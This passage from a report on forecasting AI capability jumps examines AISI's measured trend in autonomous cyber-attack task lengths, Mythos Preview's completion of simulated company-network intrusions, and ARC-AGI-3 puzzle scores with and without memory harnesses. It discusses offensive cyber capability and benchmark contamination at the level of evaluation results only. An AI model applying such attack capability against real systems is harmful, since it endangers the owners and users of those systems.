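With only six tasks, a model that passes all of them could have a true success rate as low as 54% on tasks of that length. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, 54% at eight hours would put the 80% level at a little over two hours. That is still about nine times Sonnet 4.5's result, whereas the February trend allowed for roughly a threefold rise. The trend therefore underestimated the jump, though by an uncertain amount.

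AISI doesn't claim to know whether the two models belong to a new, faster trend or are an isolated break. The test had nearly reached the limit of what it could measure, since its longest task takes 12 hours. AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, which makes the models look weaker than they are. Without the cap, success rates are so high that no task length can be calculated.

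#### What competitions had shown

Systems built to find software flaws had been improving in public for some time. In November 2024, Google announced that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year competition for systems that find and repair flaws automatically. In the semi-final in August 2024, the systems found 37% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs. In the final a year later, they found 77% of the planted flaws, as well as 18 that the organisers had not planted.

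These results were public, dated and measured, and they came at least eight months before Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own. But they concerned finding and fixing flaws, not carrying an attack through many stages. Most of the systems also combined language models with older analysis tools that specialists had spent years refining.

DARPA had run a similar contest in 2016, in which machines found and repaired flaws without human help. Anyone who took it as a warning that general AI systems would soon do the same would have been wrong for most of a decade. In 2025, horizon scanners had good reasons to treat the new contest as more than a repeat of 2016, because the success rate had doubled in one year and the winning systems used general-purpose language models.

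#### What a scan could have concluded

By February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time had fallen by over 40% in three months, a warning that even the new estimate might still be too long. The new estimate didn't depend on any one model, since leaving out a single model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's 89-day doubling time for software tasks, already public by then, implied about a fivefold rise since Sonnet 4.5, which was closer to the outcome but still too low.

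A scanning team with these figures could have concluded that the pace was at least as fast as the February estimate, and quite possibly faster, and that someone should write longer tasks immediately. It could not have predicted the month of the jump. Outsiders had even less evidence, because AISI kept its February estimate internal until after the jump.

The jump continued after the first tests, when AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview that completed both of the institute's simulated company networks, including one that no model had finished before. Scanners who watch only for new model names would have missed this improvement. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

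Effects outside the test suite followed within weeks. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Some of the rise may be due to companies hurrying to search their own code. The figure came too late to give horizon scanners an early warning, but it supports the view that the test scores reflected a real gain in capability.

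### Interactive puzzles

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of simple turn-based games on a grid of coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Members of the public can solve all of the games at first sight, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
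| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

These scores are not perfectly comparable. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that ARC Prize changed its instructions in June to tell models explicitly that they could carry notes from one turn to the next. GPT and Gemini models had been replying with only a move, which left them without notes. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000. The change probably matters little for the 0.50% score, which belongs to a Claude model, because the problem affected only GPT and Gemini models.

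Someone who extrapolated the tripling between March and June would have predicted less than 10% for early September.

#### Progress that the score concealed

The scoring rule made early progress hard to see. For each level that a model completes,

level score = min(1.15, human moves / model's moves)².

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. Suppose a model completes only the first two levels and takes five times as many moves as a person, the point at which ARC Prize stops a run. It scores 3/15 × 1/25, or 0.8%. If it later completes all five levels as efficiently as a person, it scores 100%. A flat score can hide a model's progress, as it can with the all-or-nothing scoring behind some "emergent" abilities.

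The game recordings showed more than the score did. In its notes of 1 June, ARC Prize described a game in which Opus 4.8 worked out the rule within a few moves and finished the first level in 24. Its predecessor had needed 136 moves to finish that level and never stated the rule. In another game, Opus 4.8 cleared three levels and then wasted about 490 moves on mistaken theories. A scanner reading these notes would have learned, three months before Astra, that models had started to understand the games, while the official score was still 1.5%.

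In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says that before the launch it had itself expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games the AI could solve. Instead, leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they grasp how a game works.

#### Warnings from outside the model

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use. Before the release, a team at Duke University built one that let a model run small programs to search its record of past moves. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the foundation tried this harness with Claude Opus 4.6, the score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% in a version of one game but stayed at 0.0% in another game.

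This was an excellent signal because it separated failures of memory from failures of reasoning. The model could evidently read the grid and play well in at least one game, so part of the problem lay in its memory. The foundation concluded that the best ideas from harnesses eventually get built into the models themselves, and it expected significant progress on harnesses in 2026. Both statements were public and dated, and both proved right, but neither included a score forecast that could have been wrong.

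Some equally visible work did not lead to a capability jump. In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, the winner scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which moves would change the picture, and the runner-up scored 6.71% by mapping out the possible positions. Both methods explored as many moves as possible, hoping to reach a win by chance. A scanner might have expected from these results that systematic search would succeed, but Astra later solved the games in a different way.

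A clearer warning came on 29 July, five weeks before Astra. OpenAI turned on two features for GPT-5.6 Sol, one that keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product on the easier set of games, but it had found the cause of the trouble, and its next model was almost certain to benefit.

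#### What the harness adds

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and preserves only the notes the model itself writes. The other uses the developer's own features for managing memory, like the two OpenAI had tried in July.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
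| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting has a large effect under the standard harness but hardly any with the developer's features. The one odd result under the standard harness is that Astra does better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes its reasoning in its notes, which the harness keeps, while private reasoning is lost after every move.

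For comparisons over time, 62.7% is the right figure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although they came from different harnesses. The 99.9% is the figure to use for what a customer can do with Astra today, because any paying developer can use the same features. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts such general-purpose settings and rejects only harnesses that contain knowledge of the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

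The ability may also have arrived before Astra did. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, the July model with an official score of 30.2%, cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims 99.95% with the same model. These are the companies' own results, and a harness can succeed because of what its designers knew about the games. If the results hold up, a model already on sale in July had most of the ability, and the official score came at least six weeks late.

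Targeted training could also explain part of the rise. ARC Prize suspects that developers' models had absorbed its two earlier benchmarks, because Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmarks' colour codes in its reasoning when no one had mentioned them. The foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones to prevent a repeat. TNW also notes that Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on the general index that the testing company Artificial Analysis used at the time. A scanner should therefore not assume that Astra's enormous gain on puzzles extended equally to other tasks.

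In April, a careful analyst could have predicted that scores would probably rise sharply once models had better memory, possibly within the year. By the end of July, the analyst could also have predicted that the next flagship model would probably score above 50%, but the near-perfect result would still have been a surprise.

### Missed and caught

| | Reasoning models | Cyber capability | Interactive puzzles |
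|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of signal | Papers on a technique | A measured trend and competition results | The same model with better software around it |
| Lead time | 16 months or more from the papers, two to three from the essay and press | Eight months from the DARPA final, about two from AISI's revision | About five months from the Duke result, five weeks from OpenAI's test |
| Who had the best view | OpenAI's staff | AISI and the developers | Anyone who read the foundation's paper |
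| What the signal got right | The mechanism | The direction | The cause of the low scores |
| What nobody pinned down | The date and the size | The speed | The size |

Acting on the three signals would have taken different kinds of work. A literature filter could have found the papers on thinking time, but only a specialist could have connected the work on board games with the work on checking mathematics. AISI had produced the cyber trend itself, so nobody needed to discover it, and the useful step would have been to treat the revised rate as a minimum. For the puzzles, a team could have run the decisive experiment itself, because the Duke harness worked with a model that anyone could pay to use.

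In all three cases, a purpose-built system did something impressive before a general model could do it unaided. OpenAI's step-checker came 16 months before o1-preview, the DARPA finalists eight months before Mythos Preview, and the Duke harness about five months before Astra. This suggests that scanners could regularly check what the best custom-built system can do that no model can do by itself.

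But AutoGPT and the machines in the 2016 contest were also purpose-built systems, and no general model took over their abilities within 18 months. The precision of 60% implied by three successes and two failures is worthless, because this section includes the successes only because a jump followed, and the failures are the ones that were easy to find. A team could get a reliable figure by listing, every January, each purpose-built system that beats the plain models by a wide margin, and checking 18 months later how many of those abilities the models had acquired.
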